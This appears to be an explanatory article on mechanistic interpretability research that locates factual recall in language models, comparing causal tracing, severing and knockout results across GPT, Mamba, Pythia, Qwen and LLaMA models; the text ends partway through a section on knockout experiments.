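# Where language models recall facts: testing the GPT result in larger, multilingual and non-transformer models

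## The original finding and how it was measured

Factual recall in a language model is the computation that leads from a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" to the answer "Seattle". Given the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every word-piece in its vocabulary, and for well-known facts the right continuation ranks at or near the top. The model has no database to look facts up in, so the knowledge must be somewhere in its weights. Even a small model has hundreds of millions of weights, and researchers in interpretability (the study of what neural networks compute internally) have done a lot of work to find out which ones store facts.

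In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied factual recall, mainly in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They found that recall depends heavily on two places in the network. The first is at the end of the subject's name, mainly in the feed-forward components of the lower-middle layers, and the second is at the end of the prompt, mainly in the attention components of the upper layers. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) described how the answer gets from the first place to the second. Both groups worked on GPT-style models. Other researchers have since run similar experiments on models of other sizes, families and designs, and their results partly agree with the GPT result and partly contradict it.

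### Facts, tokens and layers

Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). The model receives the subject and the relation as a prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and has to produce the object.

A language model works on tokens, the word-pieces in its vocabulary. A name often takes several tokens, so "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Two tokens matter far more than the others in what follows. The last subject token is the final piece of the subject's name ("nea", or "Tower"). The last prompt token is the final piece of the prompt ("in"), where a left-to-right model produces its answer.

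GPT-2 XL is a transformer, a network built from a stack of similar layers, in this case 48. For every token the model holds one vector after each layer, the hidden state. The stack starts from an embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself plus its position in the text, and each layer then updates the hidden state by addition:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the token's hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention component, and m(l) is the output of its feed-forward component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention computes a weighted sum over the hidden states of the current token and all earlier tokens. The MLP processes each token separately, multiplying its vector by one matrix, applying a nonlinear function, and multiplying the result by a second matrix. In GPT-2 the MLP's input includes the attention output of the same layer, while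 in some related models, such as GPT-J, the two components run in parallel.

Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the final state is the embedding plus every attention output and every MLP output. An experimenter can replace or delete any one of these terms and let the rest of the computation run. The MLP processes each token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. Whatever the model computes about the Eiffel Tower at the token "Tower" can influence the answer only if attention carries it to the token "in", either directly or through the tokens in between.

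In a left-to-right model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When the subject comes before the relation, the hidden state at "Tower" therefore cannot depend on the words "is located in". It cannot yet contain any information about whether the prompt will go on to mention the tower's city, its height or its engineer.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the states that matter. The method adapts causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The experimenter runs the model three times on the same prompt.

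In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter stores every hidden state and records the probability of the correct answer.

In the corrupted run, the researchers added random Gaussian noise to the embedding of each subject token before the first layer. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of token embeddings in ordinary text. They left the rest of the prompt unchanged, so the model received an intact relation but a garbled subject, and the probability of the correct answer dropped. They repeated this with ten noise samples for each prompt.

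The restored run starts from the same garbled subject, but the experimenter overwrites the hidden state at one token and one layer with its stored clean value. The model then computes normally. If the right answer comes back, that single state held enough information about the subject to recover the answer, even with noisy states around it. Repeating this for every token at every layer gives a grid of effects that shows where the answer can be recovered.

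The noise has to be strong. Meng and colleagues found that when its standard deviation equaled that of the embeddings, the corrupted run differed too little from the clean one to measure any effect. Two other noise distributions gave smaller effects that were still large enough for tracing.

The gap between the clean and the corrupted probability is the total effect. What a single state contributes is its indirect effect, which in raw form is a subtraction:

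raw indirect effect = p(restored) − p(corrupted)

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, divide this by the total effect:

normalised indirect effect = (p(restored) − p(corrupted)) / (p(clean) − p(corrupted))

(They also corrupt the prompt differently, by swapping in another subject, since noise may push a model into states that ordinary text never produces.)

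Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run, and restoring one hidden state raises the corrupted-run probability to 0.27. The total effect is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. The raw indirect effect is 0.27 − 0.05 = 0.22, and the normalised effect is 0.22 / 0.55 = 40%. If a less confident model gives probabilities of 0.30 clean, 0.05 corrupted and 0.15 restored, its raw effect is only 0.10, but its normalised effect is still 0.10 / 0.25 = 40%.

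Raw peak heights mean little when compared between models, so such comparisons have to use normalised values or the positions of the peaks. The normalised values are unstable when corruption barely lowers the probability, because the denominator is then close to zero. Researchers average either the raw or the normalised values over many facts to get the average indirect effect.

### The two sites in GPT-2 XL

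Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete. They let the model continue a factual prompt and kept the text if it named the correct object before any other capitalised word. Even on these facts, the model gave the correct token an average probability of only 27.0% in the clean run. The average fell to 8.47% in the corrupted run, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. They measured the following peaks against that maximum, with layers numbered from 0 to 47.

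| Restored from the clean run | Token | Peak layer | Relative depth | Average raw effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token | 15 | 0.31 | 8.7 points |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token | 17 | 0.35 | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | – | – | 1.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last prompt token | 32 | 0.67 | about 8 points |

Relative depth here is the layer number divided by 48. Restoring attention around layer 32 raised the answer's probability from 8.47% with the corrupted input to 16.5%, which gives the figure of about 8 points.

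The peak at the last prompt token, called the late site, was expected. The model computes its output from that token's final hidden state, so restoring that state restores the answer completely, and restoring the states just below it comes close. The new finding was the early site, at the end of the subject's name. Restoring a single vector there, two-thirds of the network away from the output, recovers nearly half of what was lost to the corruption (8.7 of 18.6 points). The MLPs' effect at this site is about four times that of attention.

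Each layer number in the table for MLPs or attention stands for a run of ten consecutive layers. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention component had almost no effect, so the researchers restored ten at a time and plotted the result near the middle of the run. "Layer 17" for the MLPs means layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the network. The 8.7 points for a hidden state and the 6.6 points for MLPs therefore come from interventions of different sizes, and the ratio between them does not measure the MLPs' share of the effect.

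Averaging can also hide differences between facts. When the researchers chose the most helpful run of ten MLP outputs for each fact separately, the answer's probability recovered to 23.6% on average, not far from the clean 27.0%. The best run at a fixed location reached only 15.0%. Some of that gap comes from picking the best of many noisy attempts, but some presumably reflects facts whose decisive layers or tokens lie elsewhere.

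Across a thousand facts, the decisive token strongly tends to be the last one in the subject, but there are clear exceptions, and each makes sense individually. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows", which already identifies the manufacturer. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the model depends on "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" adds little. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the model seems to rely mostly on "Madame", which looks more like a guess from a French title than knowledge of the woman.

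Meng and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the tracing on GPT-2 Medium (334 million parameters), GPT-2 Large (774 million), and two models from the open-source group EleutherAI, GPT-J (6 billion) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). Each had strong MLP effects at the last subject token, though the peak fell at different layers. But in the two EleutherAI models, attention in the very first layers also had a visible effect at that token. The researchers thought attention might store more of the facts in these models, or that a shallower network (GPT-J has 28 layers and GPT-NeoX 44) might simply have to gather the subject's name in a layer or two.

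### Severing the MLPs

A restored hidden state can affect the answer in two ways. Attention may pass it on unchanged, or later MLPs at the same token may transform it first. Restoration alone does not distinguish these, so Meng and colleagues used a second intervention, severing. They again restored a clean hidden state at the last subject token, but held all MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Any remaining effect must have reached the answer without passing through those MLPs.

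When the researchers severed the MLPs, restored states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that the low-layer state identifies the subject but doesn't yet contain the answer, and that the MLPs in between add the information needed for it. Severing attention instead produced no such difference between low and high layers. These severing results are better evidence for a special role of the MLPs than the restoration results alone, because they test a route through the network, whereas restoration only ranks components by the size of their effect.

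On this basis they proposed that each MLP in the middle layers takes an input that encodes a subject and outputs remembered properties of that subject. In their account, these outputs add up over several layers, and attention in the upper layers copies the sum to the last token. They also conjectured that the order of the middle layers hardly matters and that any one of them could store any fact. To support this, they changed individual facts by editing a single MLP.

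Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) ran the severing test on GPT-J in a follow-up paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. The gap between the effects with and without severing was large in the lower layers and shrank after layer 8, and they took layers 3 to 8 as the critical range.

### "Early", "middle" or a third of the way up

Papers name this location inconsistently. In one figure caption, Meng and colleagues place an "early site" in "middle layers". The follow-up on GPT-J uses "mid-layer" for layers 3 to 8 of 28, which most people would call low. Geva and colleagues write of "early" and "lower" MLPs, and Sen Sharma and colleagues of "early-middle layers". *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) summarises the GPT finding as one about early layers.

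Layer positions are easier to compare across models as fractions of total depth. In GPT-2 XL, the peak for hidden states is at 0.31 and the peak for MLPs is at 0.35, both roughly a third of the way up. The critical range in GPT-J runs from 0.11 to 0.29. Both models' results are well below the middle and well above the bottom. If a paper reports a peak in the "early" layers of a new model, "early" could refer to this region or to the first two or three layers, which would be a different result.

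Some of the disagreement goes beyond vocabulary. Geva and colleagues explicitly contrast their focus on lower MLPs with the earlier focus on middle ones. Relative depth is also an imperfect measure. If combining the parts of a name takes a layer or two in any network, as the GPT-J traces hint, dividing by total depth will make that step seem to shift between models of different depths, even though it takes the same number of layers in each.

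### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing shows at which states the answer is recoverable, but not the order in which information moves or what the model does with it on arrival. Geva and colleagues studied both in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 correctly completed prompts for each model. In their account, the model first enriches its representation of the subject, then passes information to the last prompt token, and finally extracts the answer.

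Enrichment happens at the last subject token. To see what a hidden state contains, the researchers passed it through the model's output stage as though it were the final state and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For the hockey player Mark Messier, the tokens from layer 25 of GPT-2 XL are mostly fragments such as "Jr", "Sr" and "era". By layer 35 they include "hockey", "NHL", "Rangers" and "Oilers". The researchers then collected the less common words in Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject and measured the share of the 50 tokens that were among them. This share, called the attributes rate, climbs through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% in the raw embeddings of GPT-2 XL, averaged over the subject's tokens.

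The next experiment was a knockout, which deletes part of an otherwise normal run. The researchers set the outputs of one kind of component at the last subject token to zero for ten consecutive layers, then measured the attributes rate in layer 40. The rate fell by about 88% without the early MLPs and by less than 30% without attention. This method measures something quite different from causal tracing and adds no noise to the input, but it points to the same kind of component. The attributes rate is a cruder measure of meaning, since the projection onto vocabulary is only approximate in the lower layers, and a word that appears near a subject on Wikipedia is not necessarily a fact about it.

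The researchers used attention knockout to trace how information flows between tokens. In each attention component, the model computes a score for every pair of tokens and converts the scores into weights. Setting a score to minus infinity makes the weight exactly zero, so the later token receives nothing from the earlier one in that layer. The researchers cut the links from the last prompt token to a chosen group of tokens, across a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and recorded how far the probability of the answer fell. They repeated this with the window at successively higher layers. Because information can move between tokens only through attention, the windows where the cut lowers the probability most are the layers where the needed information reaches the last token.

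Cutting the links to the subject's tokens did the most damage in the middle-to-upper layers, where the prediction's probability fell by up to 60% of its value (for example, from 0.60 to 0.24). Cutting the links to the remaining words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, in lower layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last prompt token before information about the subject. The order was the same whether the subject stood at the start of the prompt or later on. A finer test in GPT-2 XL left open the link to only one of the subject's tokens. The prediction usually stayed the same if that token was the subject's last, and otherwise typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability.

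Two details qualify the percentages. Information can still pass in layers below the window, which is why the researchers cut several layers at once. GPT models also perform worse without the first token of a prompt, whatever it is, and many prompts begin with the subject. When the researchers left the first token alone, the 60% drop shrank to 40%, but the peaks stayed in the same order.

In the last step, extraction, the model has to retrieve one of the many associations in the subject's hidden state. Geva and colleagues looked at what attention adds to the last prompt token in each layer, and checked whether its top word was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, mostly in the upper layers. For MLP outputs at the same token, the figure was 31.3%. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention figure to 30.2%, and blocking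 attention to the non-subject words reduced it to 31.5%, so extraction needs both. Before this step, the answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention selects the answer rather than just copying one that was already prominent.

The 2022 hypothesis holds that the facts are in the MLPs and that attention copies them. But Geva and colleagues found that in 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention component) already linked the subject to the answer. Some of the knowledge therefore seems to be in attention, even in the models used to support the MLP hypothesis. The two methods also test different things. Restoration tests whether a state is enough to bring an answer back, while knockout tests whether the model can easily do without a component or a link.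 In a network with several routes to the same answer, a component can pass one test and fail the other.

### What a replication can confirm

The GPT result consists of three claims, about token position, layer depth and type of component, and each can hold in a new model without the others. The first is that the causal peaks fall at the last subject token and the last prompt token. The second is that the subject peak is about a third of the way up the network and the prompt peak is well above it. The third is that the subject peak comes from MLPs and the prompt peak from attention. A model with a peak at the last subject token, but in its lowest layers and produced by attention, would confirm the first claim and contradict the other two. In a model without MLPs, the third claim cannot be tested in its original form, and researchers can only look for a component that plays the same role.

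There are three possible explanations for why the pattern reappears in some models and changes in others. The task of predicting text from left to right may produce it, since Sen Sharma and colleagues found both peaks in Mamba, a recurrent model with neither attention nor MLPs. The pattern may instead depend on the model family, since Choe and colleagues found that in Qwen, Alibaba's family of transformers, attention in the earliest layers had more effect at the last subject token than the MLPs did. Or it may depend on the measurement, since in those same Qwen models the restoration test pointed to early attention and the severing test did not.

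## The case that left-to-right prediction produces the pattern

After finding both sites in Mamba, Sen Sharma and colleagues speculated that learning to predict text from left to right is enough to make a model recall facts in particular places, whatever its components. They expect future left-to-right models to do the same, which makes this the broadest of the three explanations.

### The argument from reading order

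A left-to-right model processing the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played" cannot identify which Michael the text is about until it reaches "Jordan". Identifying him at that point makes the following words easier to predict. Sen Sharma and colleagues describe the end of the name as the point when "recognition of the subject is both possible and useful".

The argument about what is possible is close to a proof, because a left-to-right model has no access to later words and so cannot recognise the full name before its last token. Exceptions such as "Windows Media Player" are consistent with this, since the first word is enough in those cases.

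But a transformer that can recognise the subject at "Jordan" could also do so later. It could leave the name unprocessed, use attention to collect its pieces at "played", and look up the sport there. The "useful" half of the argument needs a reason why models don't do this, which Sen Sharma and colleagues leave mostly implicit. The reason is presumably efficiency. Training requires a prediction at every token, and facts about Jordan help with many of the predictions after his name. A model that retrieves those facts once, at the end of the name, can use them at every later token instead of retrieving them again each time. But training doesn't always find the efficient solution.

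Mamba is a good test because it stores earlier text differently. A transformer keeps the hidden states of all earlier tokens and can return to any of them, while Mamba must compress everything it has read into a running state of fixed size. Mamba therefore benefits more from identifying the subject early, before the details of the name fade from that state. If it had lacked the early site, that would have been strong evidence against the argument.

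The argument mostly predicts a token position. For depth, it predicts only an order, because a model has to put the name together before it can retrieve anything about the person, and has to retrieve it before it can answer. It gives no reason to expect the subject peak a third of the way up the network rather than halfway, or to expect MLPs at one site and attention at the other.

### Inside a Mamba block

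Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, replaced the transformer's alternation of attention and MLP with a single kind of block, which they stacked many times. As in a transformer, each block adds its output to the token's hidden state:

h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + o_i(l)

Here i is the token's position in the text, l is the block number, and o is the block's output. Two branches inside the block compute o, both starting from the previous hidden state, h_i(l−1).

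The state-space branch brings in information from earlier tokens. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W_a, then applies a convolution, which mixes the result with those of the three tokens before it, and a nonlinear function called SiLU. The result, c_i, goes into the state-space step:

z_i = A_i z_(i−1) + B_i c_i

s_i = C_i z_i + D_i c_i

The vector z is the running state, and s is what the branch reads from it. The model computes A, B and C from the current token, so each token influences how much of the past the model keeps and how much new input it adds. In the simplest case that Gu and Dao discuss, the new state is a weighted average, (1 − w) times the old state plus w times the new input. The new input barely changes the state when w is near 0 and almost entirely replaces it when w is near 1.

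The gate branch looks only at the current token. It multiplies the same hidden state by a matrix W_g and applies SiLU, which gives the gate g_i. The block then multiplies the two branches entry by entry and passes the product through an output matrix:

o_i = W_o (s_i ⊗ g_i)

(Sen Sharma and colleagues print the input to W_a as h_i(l), the hidden state after the block. This appears to be a slip in the index, because the block would then need its own result in order to compute it. Their general formula for the block uses h_i(l−1), and so do Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, a comparison of small Mamba and transformer models.)

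Gu and Dao made the Mamba block by merging a state-space block with a gated MLP, a common modern variant that multiplies the outputs of two parallel projections. Mamba therefore has no attention and no separate MLPs, but removing the convolution and the state-space step from its block leaves roughly a gated MLP. Most of the block's weights are in the three matrices W_a, W_g and W_o, with few in the state-space step. If a Mamba model stores facts in its weights, most of the room for them is in matrices that an MLP would also have.

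Two Mamba blocks hold about as many weights as one transformer layer. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, count 64 blocks in the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and 32 layers in Pythia-2.8b, an EleutherAI transformer of nearly the same size. Sen Sharma and colleagues compared these two models.

### Tracing Mamba-2.8b

The researchers traced 400 facts from six relations: the city where a place is, a country's capital, a person's occupation, an athlete's sport, a company's headquarters, and the company behind a product. For each fact, they drew a second subject that has a different answer for the same relation. For example, Pelé might replace Michael Jordan, so that the corrupted run tends towards "soccer" instead of "basketball".

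When the test swaps Jordan and Pelé, both runs contain whatever the model computes about famous athletes in general, so the measured effect of restoring a state reflects only information that distinguishes the two men. With Gaussian noise, the effect may also reflect restoring the general information that the subject is an athlete.

Restoring single hidden states had a high effect at both sites, the last subject token in the early-middle layers and the last prompt token in the late layers. On their project page, Sen Sharma and colleagues take the early site as a sign that the model stores the fact in the hidden states there.

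Some of this pattern would appear in almost any left-to-right model, even one that stored facts somewhere else. The clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the subject, so before the first block, restoring any other token has no effect. The model predicts the answer from the last prompt token, so after the final block only restoring that token matters. The effect therefore has to move from the subject to the last prompt token somewhere in between. The evidence about where facts are stored comes from what the test's design leaves open: how strongly the effect concentrates on the subject's last token, how many layers it stays there, and what the blocks do to the hidden state in the meantime.

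The researchers then restored the parts of the block separately, ten consecutive blocks at a time, and ran the same 400 facts through Pythia-2.8b.

| Restored output | At the last subject token | At the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b, state-space branch (s) | Weak | Strong |
| Mamba-2.8b, gate branch (g) | Very weak, but stronger than elsewhere | Weaker still |
| Mamba-2.8b, whole block (o) | Strong | Strong |
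| Pythia-2.8b, MLP | Strong | Weak |
| GPT-2 XL, attention | Weak | Strong |

Mamba's state-space branch behaves like attention in GPT-2 XL and matters at the end of the prompt. No part of Mamba behaves like GPT-2 XL's MLPs, which have a strong effect only at the subject. The gate has more effect at the subject than elsewhere, but the effect is too small to explain the early site.

To find what produces the early site, Sen Sharma and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the output matrix W_o by subtracting the separate effects of s and g from the effect of o. The difference was roughly zero at the late site, but a clear effect remained at the early site, and they took this as confirmation of W_o's role there.

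The equations better support reading the remainder as a measure of what restoring s and g together achieves beyond restoring each alone. W_o is the same fixed matrix in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring o is exactly equivalent to restoring both s and g. A large remainder is unsurprising when a block multiplies its branches. Multiplying a clean state-space output for Jordan by a gate computed for Pelé gives a mixture that describes neither of them. At the early site, the model's output seems to depend on both factors being correct.

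This also makes the contrast with transformers less stark than it looks in the table. In Pythia, the researchers restored the whole output of each MLP. In Mamba, they restored the two halves of an MLP-like component one at a time, and they could restore both together only by restoring the entire block, including the information it had taken from earlier tokens. The ten-block window also covered only 16% of Mamba-2.8b, while the ten-layer window covered 31% of Pythia-2.8b, which may partly explain the gate's weakness.

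### Severing the branches

For the severing test, Sen Sharma and colleagues restored the clean hidden state at one token while keeping that token's s, g or o at its value from the corrupted run.

At the last subject token, severing any of the three significantly reduced the effect of states below about layer 27 or 28. So, as in GPT-2 XL, a clean state low in the network needs further processing at the same token before it contributes much to the answer. The design of the tracing test does not guarantee this result, which is the study's best evidence that something like recall happens at the end of the subject's name.

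Severing o did the most damage, followed by g and then s. The rank of o means little, because severing the block's output cuts off both branches at once. The order of g and s is more informative, since it shows that at the subject, the gate, which looks at only one token, mattered more than the state-space branch. At the end of the prompt, severing s or o produced significant reductions at layers 47 to 50. The roles divide in the same direction as in GPT-2 XL, but much less clearly. At the subject, severing attention in GPT-2 XL produced no difference between low and high layers, whereas severing the state-space branch in Mamba did clear damage in the lower ones.

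That last comparison is complicated because the state-space output s contains information from the current token as well as from other tokens. The current token's hidden state enters s through W_a and provides one of the two factors that the block multiplies. Freezing s at its corrupted value therefore blocks information from the rest of the name, but it also corrupts the current token's own contribution. Severing attention in GPT-2 XL, by contrast, leaves the MLPs free to respond to the restored state. The experiment can't show whether Mamba spreads recall over both branches or the branches are the wrong places to intervene.

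The separation between layers is much clearer. Up to layer 46, restoring a hidden state had a strong effect only at the last subject token. After layer 46, the effect there was negligible, and the normalised effect at the last prompt token jumped to 1.0, a complete recovery of the answer. Layer 46 of 64 is a relative depth of 0.72, close to the 0.67 where attention at the last prompt token peaks in GPT-2 XL. When the researchers blocked information from leaving the subject's tokens, they found a drop at layers 43 to 48, which fits this shift from the subject to the last prompt token.

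Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size as Mamba, shows a similar but more gradual change of role. The argument from reading order predicts two stages but doesn't explain why Mamba, a recurrent model, separates them more sharply.

### Linear relation decoding

Sen Sharma and colleagues also compared how the two models get from the subject to the answer, with a method from Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. The idea is to replace everything the model does after recognising the subject with one simple formula per relation:

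final state ≈ β J x + b

Here x is the hidden state at the last subject token in some intermediate layer, and the final state is the vector that is converted into the model's answer. J is the Jacobian, a matrix showing how much each entry of the final state changes when an entry of x changes slightly. The vector b is a constant offset. Hernandez and colleagues added the scaling factor β because the formula otherwise underestimated the size of the changes.

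To build the formula for "plays the instrument", an experimenter runs the model on prompts about a few musicians and averages the Jacobians and offsets. The experimenter then tests the formula on other musicians. For example, given the hidden state for Carol Jantsch, the formula should produce "tuba", as the full model does. The formula's faithfulness is the share of subjects for which it produces the same token as the full model.

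In GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues found faithfulness above 60% for almost half of the 47 relations they tested. The formula did much worse when they applied it to the subject's raw embedding. A single linear map can therefore approximate the later part of the computation, but not the earlier part, where the model enriches the subject's representation.

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested the 26 factual relations in the same dataset, using five examples for each. Faithfulness exceeded 50% for 10 relations in Mamba-2.8b and for 11 in Pythia-2.8b. Both models did badly on relations with many possible answers. GPT-J had the same difficulty with the company CEO relation, in which nearly every company has a different answer.

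The near-tie suggests that the later layers do similar amounts of work in the two architectures, though the counts alone don't show that the same relations are linear in both. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) also points out that faithfulness can be inflated when the model and the formula both return the same default answer for a relation. If most athletes in a sample play football, a formula that always returns "football" will look faithful. Sen Sharma and colleagues marked the score of a random guess for each relation, which only partly guards against this problem.

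Linear decoding provides less evidence than tracing about where models recall facts, because the experimenter chooses the token in advance. The method reads only the hidden state at the subject's last token. A good result shows that this state contains enough information to compute the answer.

### Does the task explain the result?

The claim about token position holds up well in Mamba-2.8b, though the model may pass on some of the information slightly later. In a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, Wang and colleagues found that the convolution often makes a token's information enter the running state one position late. If the larger model does this with names, it recognises Jordan at "Jordan" but may add some of the information about him to the running state at "professionally".

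The depths match less closely. The subject site is again in the lower part of the network, with the prompt site well above it, but the large effect of severing ends at a relative depth of about 0.29 in GPT-J and about 0.43 in Mamba. The researchers corrupted the prompts differently and severed different parts, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, they don't support the idea that a left-to-right model must finish processing the subject a third of the way up.

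Other evidence suggests that Mamba and transformers arrange their layers similarly. Wang and colleagues decomposed the hidden states of the small Mamba and of Pythia-160M into features, directions that respond to recognisable things in the text, and looked for the best match in Mamba for each Pythia feature. The matches had an average correlation of 0.74, against 0.76 between two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. A feature from layer 3 of Pythia's 12 typically had its match around layer 6 of Mamba's 24, at the same relative depth. However, the best matches were mostly features that respond to a single token, which are much simpler than knowledge of what sport somebody played. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, likewise found that most of the transformer methods they tried, such as steering a model's output by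 adding a vector to its hidden states, also work on recurrent models. These results make a shared organisation plausible, but they don't show where either kind of model recalls facts.

Mamba also keeps information in a running state, which a tracing grid of hidden states doesn't include. Wang and Reid tried to read both the hidden states and the running state of several Mamba models for intermediate concepts, the ones a model needs to reach an answer. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the running state gave better results than the hidden states on five of six families of tasks.

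Even a perfect match in Mamba-2.8b wouldn't show that left-to-right prediction causes the pattern, because Mamba and the transformers share more than that task. Gu and Dao trained Mamba with the same tokenizer and dataset as Pythia, and on the same number of tokens, 300 billion. Differences in the training text therefore can't explain differences between their results, but similarities may come from the text they share. (The dataset, the Pile, dates from 2020 and GPT-2 from 2019, so the Pile can't explain the result in GPT-2 XL.) Both architectures also build up a hidden state by repeated addition through many layers, and both process each token through large matrices that can store associations. Any of these similarities could favour the same two sites. Wang and Reid warn that comparing released models doesn't isolate architecture from training, scale or competence. For the same reason,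 such comparisons don't isolate the effect of the prediction task.

The result from one Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters removes one rival explanation, that the two sites require separate attention and MLP components, but it can't establish that left-to-right prediction causes the pattern. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the case against that rival explanation. It found the same late flow from the subject to the end of the prompt in several sizes of Mamba and its successor, Mamba-2. But more left-to-right models can only show that the pattern is common among them. Testing whether left-to-right prediction is necessary requires models trained on a different task. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both sites in such models too, with a weaker early peak.

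Comparing two transformers is enough to refute the strong claim that left-to-right prediction determines which type of component recalls facts. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-2 XL both predict text from left to right and have the same kinds of components, but *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) finds that attention plays an important role in Qwen's early layers. The two models divide the work differently, so something other than the task must determine which component does what.

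## The case that the location depends on the model family

Choe and colleagues argue that left-to-right transformers may recall facts using different components because their developers designed and trained them differently. They report that LLaMA, Meta's family of open models, shows the early MLP effects that Meng and colleagues found in GPT, while Qwen relies more on early attention.

The dispute is about the type of component. Choe and colleagues focused on the last subject token in every model, and the effects they describe there are mostly in early layers, regardless of model family. Their results have little bearing on the claims about token position and depth.

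### Seventeen models from three lineages

Choe and colleagues tested five GPT models (four sizes of GPT-2, plus GPT-J), three LLaMA models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, and four distilled models from DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the distilled models by taking smaller existing models, three from Qwen and one from LLaMA, and training them further on text generated by its own larger model, R1.

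DeepSeek is therefore not a fourth independent family. Eight of the 17 models descend from Qwen, five belong to the GPT group and four descend from LLaMA. The eight Qwen descendants can show that a pattern holds across sizes within one lineage, but they count as only one case in a comparison between families, because they share a developer, a style of tokenizer and presumably much of their training text.

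The facts came from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of 21,919 factual statements. Choe and colleagues sampled 100 for which the model predicted the right object. Meng and colleagues had averaged over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, so the newer averages are noisier.

### Restoration and the Gini coefficient

The first experiment repeats the 2022 causal tracing experiment. Restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had a large effect in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, while restoring early attention outputs had a large effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model built on it.

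Choe and colleagues state this result more strongly in their abstract than in their appendix. In the abstract, they report that attention contributes more than the MLPs in Qwen, but in the appendix, which covers the other model sizes, they report that the two contribute jointly in Qwen's early layers. They present the effects as heat maps of raw probabilities, so it is hard to judge how much more attention contributes, if it does contribute more.

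They then measured how strongly each component's effect concentrates in a few layers, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σ_i Σ_j |E_i − E_j| / (2 L Σ_i E_i)

E_i is the effect of layer i, and L is the number of layers. In a model with four layers and effects of (0, 0, 0, 1), the last layer differs by 1 from each of the other three. The double sum includes each pair twice, so it equals 6. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 1 = 8, so G is 6/8 = 0.75, the highest possible value for four layers. If all four layers have the same effect, every difference is zero and G is 0.

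In the Qwen and DeepSeek-Qwen models, attention's effect was concentrated in particular early layers. In most GPT and LLaMA models it was spread more evenly, though not in GPT-2 Small or GPT-2 Large. Choe and colleagues treat the concentration as further evidence that attention plays a key role in Qwen.

The Gini coefficient doesn't measure the size of the effects. Effects of (0, 0, 0, 0.01) across four layers give 0.75, while effects of (1, 1, 1, 1) give 0, although their total is 400 times as large. A high value for attention shows that its effect is concentrated in a few layers, which helps an experimenter decide where to intervene, but it doesn't show that attention contributes more than the MLPs.

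### Severing

Choe and colleagues used the concentration results to choose one layer per component for the severing test. They recorded how much of a restored state's effect disappeared when they severed that layer. Choe and colleagues give these layers and losses for their four main models:

| Model (number of layers) | Attention layer | Effect lost | MLP layer | Effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
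| GPT-2 XL (48) | 0 | 31.32% | 15 | 69.52% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B (16) | 8 | 10.82% | 3 | 89.40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (28) | 4 | 8.25% | 4 | 83.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (28) | 4 | −0.14% | 5 | 83.60% |

Suppose restoring a state in Qwen2.5-1.5B raises the answer's probability by 10 percentage points. Severing the attention layer leaves about 9.2 of those points, while severing the MLP layer leaves about 1.6.

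On this test, the MLPs matter far more than attention in all four models. Attention matters most in GPT-2 XL, which should depend on it least if the restoration results indicate where recall happens. In the distilled model, severing attention slightly strengthened the effect. When Choe and colleagues extended the test to the other models and to all layers, severing the early MLPs again caused a substantial loss in every family, and severing attention in the Qwen descendants again caused a smaller loss.

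### Knockout

The third experiment adapts the knockout of Geva and colleagues. Choe and colleagues zeroed the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token for five consecutive layers at a time. Their score is a variant of the attributes rate, which compares a model's top 50 tokens with words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject.

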